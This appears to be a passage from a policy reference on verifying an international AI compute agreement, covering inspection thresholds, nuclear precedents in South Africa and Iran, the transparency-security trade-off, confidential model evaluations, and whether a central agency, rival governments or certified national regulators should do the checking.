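If missing a hidden cluster is nine times as bad as making a needless visit, inspectors should visit whenever the chance of a hidden cluster is above 10%. If a false finding of violation is four times as bad as delaying a true one, the agency should wait until the chance of a violation is above 80%. By these standards, the power anomaly alone, at 24%, would justify a visit to the warehouse, but even both clues together would not justify a finding. The thresholds depend on how bad each mistake is judged to be, so a government that feared cheating more would choose lower ones.

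### From doubt to referral

The agency would therefore need responses for cases that are neither clear compliance nor clear violations. Baker and colleagues suggest several, from least to most burdensome. The table adds a final referral and one way to divide decisions between staff and a board of member countries. As at the IAEA, staff would establish the facts, and the board would make the most political decisions.

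| Step | What happens | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The country explains a discrepancy | The agency's analysts |
| Focused visit | Inspectors check more chips, records and staff at the suspicious site | The agency's director |
| More intrusive monitoring | Inspectors see details that the tests normally hide | The director if the country agrees, otherwise the board |
| Temporary halt | The country switches off some or all of its declared chips | The board, through an emergency procedure |
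| Referral | The board finds a violation and reports it to governments or the Security Council | The board |

Most cases should end at the first step. Baker and colleagues cite a recommendation from earlier arms control that countries set up a standing commission of experts to settle misunderstandings and technical violations promptly. The warehouse's owner, for example, might explain the electricity bill by showing invoices for an industrial freezer.

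If the explanation was inadequate, the director could send inspectors to the building and temporarily increase random checks on the same owner's declared sites. The IAEA sometimes responds to an ambiguous finding by repeating a nuclear facility's entire inventory, which is slow and expensive but usually leaves less in dispute.

More intrusive monitoring would put secrets at risk. If a test failed, a trusted cluster could release more than its usual short verdict to explain why, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. They would first let more of the developer's own employees examine the declaration, and would let inspectors read the code only if that did not resolve the question.

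A temporary halt would be expensive. At $2 an hour to rent an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, switching off 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost $144 million. Halting such a site after each of the four yearly false alarms would cost $576 million a year. A halt would also affect only declared chips, so if the agency suspected that the warehouse held a secret cluster, switching off a data centre elsewhere would not stop that cluster.

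Before a referral, the board would have to decide whom to blame. A cloud customer might have broken the rules without the provider's knowledge, or a company without its government's. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they discover. A government would then look innocent if it reported a company promptly, and complicit if it said nothing about a violation it should have noticed.

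Some cases might never become clear. A country could commit small, ambiguous violations and offer a plausible excuse for each, so Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could impose partial penalties. Such penalties would sometimes punish an innocent country, so the board should probably reserve them for repeated problems. In Daley's example of an American-Chinese agreement, the two countries decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, which would at least prevent an argument about the rules during a crisis.

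### When a country refuses access

The agency could not force its way into a building. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusing entry a procedural violation, so that the board could act without proving what was inside. The board could also presume that the country was hiding something more serious.

How much a refusal reveals depends on what the agency asked for. Suppose 80% of governments with a hidden cluster would refuse a visit, and 20% of innocent governments would also refuse because the building contains military secrets. A refusal is then four times as likely if there is a cluster, and it raises the chance of one from 24% to 56%. If inspectors offered to work under agreed limits that hid unrelated equipment, perhaps only 5% of innocent governments would still refuse. A refusal would then raise the chance to 83%. The agency should therefore offer a reasonable compromise before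 it draws conclusions.

The agency would also need a deadline for settling disputes over access. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed up to 24 days when the dispute was over a suspicious site. In that time, the owner of a hidden cluster could empty the building or, with enough chips, finish a banned training run. A deadline of a few days would be more useful, with cameras or guards at the exits while the talks continued.

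If the country still refused, the agency could keep collecting evidence from outside and announce that it could no longer confirm compliance. Governments would then decide how to respond, for example by stopping chip exports to the country or suspending their own commitments. The agency should keep this announcement separate from a finding of violation, because uncertainty about compliance calls for a different response than cheating does. Two nuclear cases show why this distinction matters.

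### South Africa: reconstructing a finished programme

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors had to determine whether the declaration included everything its uranium enrichment plants had ever produced. The older plant had stopped producing highly enriched uranium in November 1989, and South Africa had since partly dismantled it.

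The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors reconstructed 15 years of production by comparing accounting ledgers with operating logs and with electricity data going back to 1980. They checked random samples of the records and looked closely at periods when output changed. They were lucky that the records existed, because safeguards agreements required countries to keep them for only five years.

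The uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants showed discrepancies. Inspectors thought poor measurement might explain them. Managers at the older plant, for example, had not measured the leftover uranium carefully because it was worth little. The other records were consistent with one another and with the declared production. Inspectors also visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and found no sign that anyone had used it to test nuclear explosives. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

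Six months later, President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. It had dismantled the programme before signing its safeguards agreement, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Neither the declaration nor the IAEA's 1992 report had mentioned any weapons. *在南非的核查* ("Verification in South Africa"), by three officials from the IAEA's safeguards department (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), recounts that the revelation concerned seven devices and that the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the inspection team.

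By September 1993 inspectors had accounted for the uranium used in South Africa's weapons programme. They concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the older plant could have produced. In 1992 they had got the amount of material roughly right but missed what the country had done with it. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it counted every chip correctly but had only the operator's word for how the chips were used.

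In *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*, South Africa's ambassador to the IAEA said that the IAEA took nearly 18 years to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA's work accounted for only part of the delay. It also needed an Additional Protocol to draw that conclusion, and South Africa adopted one in 2002.

A finished training run would be harder to reconstruct than uranium production, because it may leave only some files and an electricity bill, while enrichment leaves a product and waste that inspectors can measure. An AI agreement should therefore require countries to preserve power data, job records and hashes of saved models from the day they sign. For earlier years, the agency might have to accept a rough estimate and focus on where the chips and models are now.

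### Iran since 2002

Unlike South Africa, which cooperated with inspectors, Iran has often resisted them. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspections then uncovered years of undeclared work. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the revelation.

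The 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% and gave inspectors more access. It was meant to keep Iran about a year away from being able to make a weapon, which would leave time to respond to a violation. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Meanwhile, the IAEA was trying to find out why it had detected uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared.

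Iran's failure to explain those traces led to the Board's second finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month, Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA and criticised it for not condemning the attacks. Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities before the end of the year, according to TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*, but a second war began on 28 February 2026.

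The Board needed a separate resolution to refer the 2025 finding to the Security Council, and passed it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that Russia and China voted against it and can veto any Security Council action. An analyst at the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

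Iran's foreign ministry argued that any non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, but they cannot explain the 2025 finding, which came before them and concerned older activities.

In mid-November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to Iran's main nuclear facilities, though inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA other inspections could not resume until the United States stopped making military threats against it. The IAEA proposed a gradual return but had not agreed on a date with Iran.

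The biggest unknown is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA put at 440.9 kg just before the attacks. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA believes that over 200 kg remains at one site but cannot verify this. It has also never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The attacks prevented the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

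In its report of 13 November, the IAEA says it is "not able to conclude" that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews rightly notes that this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. Governments have to decide how to respond without knowing whether it has.

Good evidence might not have prevented the war with Iran. Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors cannot measure a decision the way they can measure enrichment. Brundage expects similar gaps in AI, where inspectors might know about every large data centre but not whether a company had disabled an important safety feature.

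He also warns that a dangerous change in AI could take only hours. The Board took almost 15 months to move from its finding to a referral. If the hypothetical country used all 520,000 of its chips together, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 13 hours. No board could investigate, debate and vote that quickly, so members would need to agree beforehand how to respond on the day a country switched off the monitors.

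## How much can be disclosed without spreading secrets

A government that refuses an inspection may be hiding a violation or protecting secrets unrelated to the agreement. Showing the agency more makes the government's claims easier to believe, but it also increases what rivals, thieves and imitators could learn if the information spread. The agreement therefore has to specify who sees what, and how much each restriction reduces the credibility of a government's claims.

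### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control treaties is that inspectors would learn more than whether a country is complying. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

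Their model has two countries. One could secretly build a weapon, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming itself. Both would save money with a deal in which the first country does not arm and the second rewards it with concessions. The deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** monitoring detects cheating often enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** monitoring does not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

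Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the transparency requirement is:

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *pG* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward that the country loses if others find out, *G* is how much better off it would be with the weapon than if caught without it, and *c* is the cost of trying.

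Suppose *p* is 10%, *R* is 20, *G* is 100 and *c* is 1. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 39%. If satellites and spies provide only a 15% chance, the deal needs inspections. It can work if inspections that raise the chance to 39% expose little else. But if the other side would exploit what it learned from any inspections that raised the chance above 30%, no level of monitoring satisfies both countries.

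A programme that succeeds faster needs much closer monitoring. If *p* doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 94%. AI might be harder still, because the model assumes that everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists, whereas a country could use a powerful AI system in secret.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two countries could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected country could open up until any cheating was certain to be detected. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both countries can arm.

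### Warships, missiles and Iraq

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on negotiations from three periods:

| Negotiation | Could outsiders detect cheating without inspections? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No | Yes | No treaty |
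| US and Soviet long-range missiles, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Treaty without inspections |
| US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1980–1983 | No | Yes | No treaty |
| The same missiles, 1985–1987 | No | Much less, after a redesign | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No lasting deal |

Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could check whether they had. Britain refused such inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty wanted to hide the "bareness of the cupboard" from France, which was relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

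In Iraq, the office that concealed weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who investigated that office would have learned how to reach him while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons.

The missile talks show that negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military objected more to hide incompetence than to protect real strengths.

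### What the theory leaves out

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that monitoring design matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Governments may also want more from arms control than savings. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists its three main purposes as disarmament, stability, and advantage over a rival.

Coe and Vaynman reply that a government seeking superiority should still want to spend as little as possible to get it. Their reply is less convincing when the two sides disagree about who would win, because their model assumes that both know what each could gain from conflict. If the United States and China each expected to lead in AI, no deal could give both of them as much as they expected from competing.

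Iraq is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can know whether more access for inspectors would have changed the United States' decision to invade in 2003. Inspectors had already been back in the country for nearly four months. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fully open inspections would have prevented the war. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from events such as leadership changes can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

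The trade-off still helps show which AI rules would be easiest to agree on. Giant data centres, like battleships, are slow to build and visible from above. Rules on how chips are used resemble limits on air forces, because the same equipment has civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology.

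How much an inspection reveals depends largely on what else is in the building. Inspecting a data centre that serves only commercial customers would expose trade secrets, but far more would be exposed if the centre also ran intelligence work. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

### Which variables are most dangerous to leak

Baker and colleagues consider declarations about the *ownership* of chips less sensitive than declarations about their *use*, because the latter contain models and algorithms that would benefit anyone who obtained them. The table extends this into a rough ranking, from least to most harmful:

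| Variable | What a leak gives away | Who gains most | Can anyone undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Strategic strength or weakness | Rival governments | No, but the figures go out of date within months |
| Size and timing of training runs | A developer's pace and part of its recipe | Competing developers | No, but the information loses value after the model's release |
| Site lists | Targets for attack or sabotage | Hostile armed forces and saboteurs | Partly: owners can add protection but cannot easily move |
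| Evaluation results | Which models help with dangerous tasks, and possibly how | Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments | Partly: developers can fix the model, but not erase what people learned |
| Training methods | How to get more from the same chips | Any capable developer | No |
| Model weights | The capability itself | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | No |

A low chip count can be as sensitive as a high one, just as Britain's empty stores were sensitive. The size and timing of training runs would mostly interest competitors. A competitor that learned a company had started a 90-day run on 100,000 reference chips in March could expect a model trained with about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to be ready for testing by summer. The number of parameters and tokens would also show how the company had balanced model size against the amount of training data.

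Site lists are more dangerous because data centres are hard to move. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target data centres to harm their rivals. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk. The largest data centres are already on public maps, so a leak would do most harm if it revealed small sites, floor plans or details of the power supply.

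The harm from leaked evaluation results depends on how detailed they are. A criminal might use a score to choose which model to steal, while a full record of a test could include dangerous instructions. Leaked questions would also spoil later tests, because developers could train their models on those questions, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

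A leaked training method could weaken the agreement. If the method saved as much compute as the transformer did, developers who learned it could use 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that previously required 10^25 FLOP. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would then no longer prevent them from building such a model.

A thief who stole a model's weights would not need to train it. Training the example model, which has 400 billion parameters, took 20,000 chips 52 days and would cost about $50 million at $2 per chip-hour. Its weights take up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, equal to the memory of ten H100s. A thief might therefore run the model on about a dozen chips, too few to require registration even under MIRI's strict draft treaty.

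### Ranges, totals and delays

The simplest way to protect a figure is to publish a less precise one. The country with 520,000 chips could report "500,000 to 600,000". But 20,000 chips could then go missing without taking the total outside that range. That is over six times the 3,200 chips that could carry out a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. Totals can also reveal how many chips a single site holds. If the national figure rose by 60,000 in the quarter when only one data centre opened, anyone could guess how many chips that data centre held.

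Delaying disclosure protects information that loses value quickly, such as the timing of a training run, but it also gives a cheating country more time. In six months, 3,200 undeclared chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The agency could avoid both problems by collecting exact figures immediately but either publishing only ranges or delaying publication. Outsiders would then have to trust the agency's arithmetic and would lose the chance to notice errors themselves.

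### Sealed commitments

A country could also give the agency a hash of its declaration and keep the original until the agency had a reason to ask for it. As with the hashes of network traffic, this would stop the country from changing its records later, but not from hashing false records.

For a list of chips, the country would not have to open everything at once:

1. It hashes each chip's record together with a long random number, so that nobody can find the record by hashing likely guesses.
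2. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains.
3. It gives that final hash to the agency.
4. The agency *then* chooses some records at random, and the country reveals those records, their random numbers and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.

For a list of 520,000 chips, the pairing takes 19 rounds, so checking an opened record requires only 19 other hashes. Opening 300 records would reveal less than 0.06% of the list.

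Sealing records takes away much of the agency's ability to compare sources. Analysts could not match serial numbers with export records, or notice the same chip on two countries' lists, until someone opened the sealed records. Sealing therefore suits job records and saved models, which inspectors need only occasionally, better than the chip register, which they would use constantly. If a country refuses to open a record or claims to have lost it, the agreement should treat that like a refusal to admit inspectors.

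### Managed access

Sometimes inspectors have to enter a building full of unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, allows for this through "managed access". If one member accuses another of a violation and requests a challenge inspection, the inspected country may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether relevant substances are present
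- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also provides for managed access, as long as the IAEA can still obtain credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

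At a data centre, the operator could cover screens and customers' names while inspectors counted chips and read serial numbers. Under random access, where inspectors choose a limited number of rooms to enter, the loss of credibility is easy to calculate. If one of ten locked rooms holds undeclared chips, inspectors have a 30% chance of finding them if they may choose three rooms, and an 80% chance if they may choose eight.

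Agreeing on the limits also takes time. Under the chemical convention, up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, although they can monitor vehicles leaving it in the meantime. For AI, countries should agree on standard limits in advance. The chemical precedent has also had little testing, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

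### Pass-or-fail results

Like the sensor in the missile treaty, a trusted cluster could release only "pass" or "fail". This protects secrets well if inspectors can run only a few tests, but 20 pass-or-fail results are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. An inspector who could choose any test might learn a model's exact design through a series of them, for example by testing whether it has more than 500 billion parameters and, if not, whether it has more than 250 billion. The agreement would have to limit the number of tests and their subjects.

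Test results are also hard to check. The tests might have to be secret so that a developer could not prepare its model to pass them, but the developer would then have to trust that they were fair. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the approved software restrict what a secret test can do, for example by allowing the test to run a model but not to read its individual weights.

### Inspectors and the IAEA's confidentiality rules

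An agency can avoid the trade-off if it tells governments only whether a country complies. Coe and Vaynman say this could fail if the agency is biased or if another country penetrates it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM in Iraq.

IAEA staff must not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Countries can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive facility designs on the country's premises instead of sending the designs to Vienna. The Additional Protocol also requires a system for handling confidential information, including conditions of employment for staff and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board periodically reviews this system.

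These rules have not prevented every breach. In 2012 hackers stole the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts from an old IAEA server and published them. In June 2025 the director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iranian authorities had obtained IAEA documents some years earlier. Restricted reports on Iran regularly reach journalists soon after member countries receive them. None of these incidents ended safeguards, but a similar theft of model weights would do permanent damage, so the agency should avoid holding weights at all.

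Rules about who can be an inspector offer some protection for secrets, but they also make qualified inspectors harder to recruit. Excluding a country's rivals from its inspection teams would reassure it, but much of the world's expertise in frontier AI is American or Chinese. Inspectors could also agree not to work for an AI company for, say, two years after leaving the agency. That would make recruitment even harder, since companies already pay far more.

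Countries can reject individual IAEA inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to it. An AI agreement could let each country reject a few inspectors when the agency first proposes them, but none once an investigation has begun.

### Confidential tests of AI models

When a model is tested, the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the tester wants to keep its questions secret. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried to protect both. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they used Confidential Computing to set up a secure enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

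The pilot worked as follows:

1. The institute and Anthropic each put an asset on their own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the fakes to write the test.
3. Both organisations reviewed the code and could check a signed statement of the software in the enclave.
4. Once both had approved, their servers sent the assets to the enclave in encrypted form.
5. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

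The assets were GPT-2 (an old model that anyone can download) and five rows of a biology dataset, which stood in for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer, test and return of results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a confidential test, but did not test whether a determined attacker could break the protection. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips might leak more secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve the main goal of protecting both sides' actual secrets.

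A second project came closer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside testers had used an enclave to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model whose weights are secret. The questions came from unpublished collections belonging to Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an AI industry group. The testers could not see the weights, and the enclave was meant to stop Google from seeing the questions.

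However, the testers still had to trust Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. Here, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the questions, and its services also signed and verified the statement about the enclave's software.

Trask and colleagues had designed a way for each side to hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. Adapting Google's software to this design was too much work, so some of the code could not be inspected. AVERI, the research institute that ran the MLCommons test, knowingly accepted this. China would probably not accept the same terms for a test of an American model.

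The method also has to work for larger models. The second project used a single H100, but the largest models need many chips and therefore many connected enclaves. Baker and colleagues have reasons to expect that attackers could hack current versions of the technology. Work is continuing, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined. An agency's confidential test would also have to include a hash of the model, so that inspectors could check that the developer had submitted the model it was using.

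### Who should see what

The following division is this reference's own synthesis. It gives wider access to information that soon goes out of date and the narrowest access to anything a thief could copy and use.

| Variable | Public | Member states | Agency staff | Sealed machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | National range, once a year | National total, every quarter | Exact counts and serial numbers | Nothing |
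| Size and timing of training runs | Number of large runs, six months late | Approximate size of each run, after it ends | Exact figures, before the run starts | Nothing |
| Site lists | Number of sites | Region and approximate power of large sites | Addresses and floor plans | Nothing |
| Evaluation results | Number of models that passed or failed | Pass or fail for each model | Scores, for a few named staff | Questions and full answers |
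| Training methods | Nothing | Whether they follow the rules | Hashes and pass-or-fail results | Code and training data |
| Model weights | Nothing | Nothing | Hashes | The weights |

Member states would see national chip totals so they could compare them with their own intelligence. A government that believed a rival had 800,000 chips would notice if the rival declared only 520,000, and could alert the agency.

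The strongest objection to this division is that governments would have to accept the agency's word on the most important questions. Suppose the sealed machine reported that a Chinese model had failed a test for dangerous abilities. China could say the machine was faulty or the test unfair, and the agency could not settle the argument by publishing the model. In the North Korean case, by contrast, the IAEA's Board saw the satellite images for itself. A verdict based on secret evidence might not persuade enough governments to act, and a country that knew this would have less reason to comply.

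The objection is serious, and the agency could answer only part of it. It could repeat the test on a second machine, with hardware China had chosen, to rule out a fault in the first. It could also let Chinese experts read the questions and their own model's answers to show that the test was fair. Once they had seen the questions, the agency would have to write new ones for the next test. Other governments would still have to rely on the agency's account.

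## Who should do the checking: an agency, rival governments or national regulators

A single agency could collect declarations, inspect sites and report to a board. Rival governments could instead inspect each other directly, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear weapons. Or an international body could leave inspections to national regulators and check only that the regulators do their job.

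| | Central agency | Rival governments | Certified national regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | IAEA | New START, a US-Russian treaty | Financial Action Task Force |
| Who holds the data | The agency | The two governments | Each country's regulator |
| Who inspects | International staff | Each side visits the other | Regulators, or auditors they approve |
| Who judges | A board of member countries | Each government for itself | The other members |
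| Who pays | All members, through contributions | Mostly each government for its own inspectors | National budgets and companies, plus a small shared secretariat |

### A central agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and share the benefits of AI, as well as develop safeguards and monitor whether countries follow them.

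Inspections would come last. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models and strengthen their existing network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance. It would not try out audits and inspections of data centres until the fifth phase. Before that, national regulators would do most of the checking, under rules that became stricter over time. For example, a company that now only has to announce a large training run might later need approval for it.

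The best argument for an agency is that its inspectors would give every member the same findings. Countries such as Norway and Kenya have no spies in Chinese data centres, so without an agency they would have to take the word of the United States or China. An agency could also compare declarations from many countries and notice when two of them list the same chip.

The main weakness of an international agency is that governments would have to agree on a lot before it could do anything useful, including its budget, its access rights and how it would protect secrets. Belfield expects that building such institutions may take years or decades.

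### Rival governments

New START was in force from February 2011 to February 2026 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Twice a year, each side told the other the number, types and locations of its missiles and bombers. Each side also reported changes as they happened. Every missile and bomber had its own identification code.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they would visit only after they had landed in the country. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. A joint commission discussed disputes but could not rule on them, so each government decided for itself whether the other was complying.

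The best argument for having rival governments inspect each other is that governments trust their own inspectors more than anyone else's. The arrangement is also reciprocal, so the United States would hesitate to demand access to a Chinese laboratory if China could then demand the same in California. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. New START supports the point about trust, since two countries that deeply distrusted each other carried out more than 300 inspections under it.

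But neither side could make the other continue. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. President Putin said Western governments were helping Ukraine attack Russia's strategic bomber bases, and that it was absurd to expect Russia to let Americans inspect such sites. The United States stopped sending Russia its own data later that year.

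Putin's complaint illustrates the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn how to attack what they inspect. The same trade-off would apply to a data centre that ran military models. New START also counted hundreds of missiles and bombers on each side, while an AI agreement would cover millions of chips. If inspectors made 18 random visits a year to 200 declared sites, each site would have only a 9% chance of a visit that year. The two governments would therefore need monitoring equipment they both trusted. Other countries would see only what the two chose to publish.

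### Certified national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Trager and co-authors, proposed the third arrangement. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, and members would restrict trade in AI with countries that failed certification. Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued for a new version in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He modelled it on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

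The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies. Its members assess whether each country's laws and regulators work, but it doesn't send inspectors into banks. The members add countries that fall short to a "grey" or "black" list. Banks must examine transactions with blacklisted countries more closely, and many stop doing business there. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

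An AI version could require governments to:

- ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure
- make companies accept monitoring and safety tests by third parties
- allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision, and only if people can stop it.

Trager points out that outsiders could easily see whether a country had adopted such rules, because laws are public. Officials could find out whether the United States requires companies to report incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without visiting the companies.

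Companies that rent out computing power would provide some of the evidence on whether developers followed the rules. A Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* ("A 'grey list' for AI, as for money laundering"), explains that these companies could analyse activity on their systems and report violations, as banks do. If every member required this, no provider would lose customers to a competitor that monitored less closely. A worldwide register of computing power could follow later.

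The best argument for this plan is speed. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months, but sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. The plan would also place fewer demands on companies, because foreign inspectors would never enter their buildings.

The main weakness is that a good law does not prove that data centres follow it. The regulator might lack the staff to enforce the law, or the government might tell the regulator to ignore a secret project. Trager accepts that the plan could not match nuclear verification or stop secret government programmes unless governments added chip tracking and on-site inspections.

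Members may also be lenient with each other. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on finding out who really owns a company, but the FATF did not put the country on either of its lists. An AI body would face the same problem immediately, because the United States has no national law requiring developers to accept outside tests.

The three arrangements overlap. Belfield would also have the agency certify national regulators, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The arrangements differ in practice in who may enter a building when the evidence is unclear. Certification might be enough for rules that governments mostly want to enforce anyway, such as incident reporting, but a training limit that the United States or China had strong reasons to break would need outside inspectors.

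### Where the nuclear model misleads

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of military technology, think nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a single dangerous product. They prefer rules for particular sectors to one system designed to keep the technology from spreading.

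This is a good objection to an agency that tried to control AI in general, but a weaker one to an agency that only counted chips at the largest sites. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Brundage also thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones.

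The nuclear analogy is more misleading about politics. Under the NPT, most countries agreed to forgo weapons they did not have, while the five recognised nuclear powers remained largely uninspected. An AI agreement would require the two leading countries to accept limits on something they already have and their companies sell. The nuclear system also grew slowly. The Additional Protocol dates from 1997, 40 years after the IAEA was founded, and an AI agency that took that long to acquire its full powers would be of little use.

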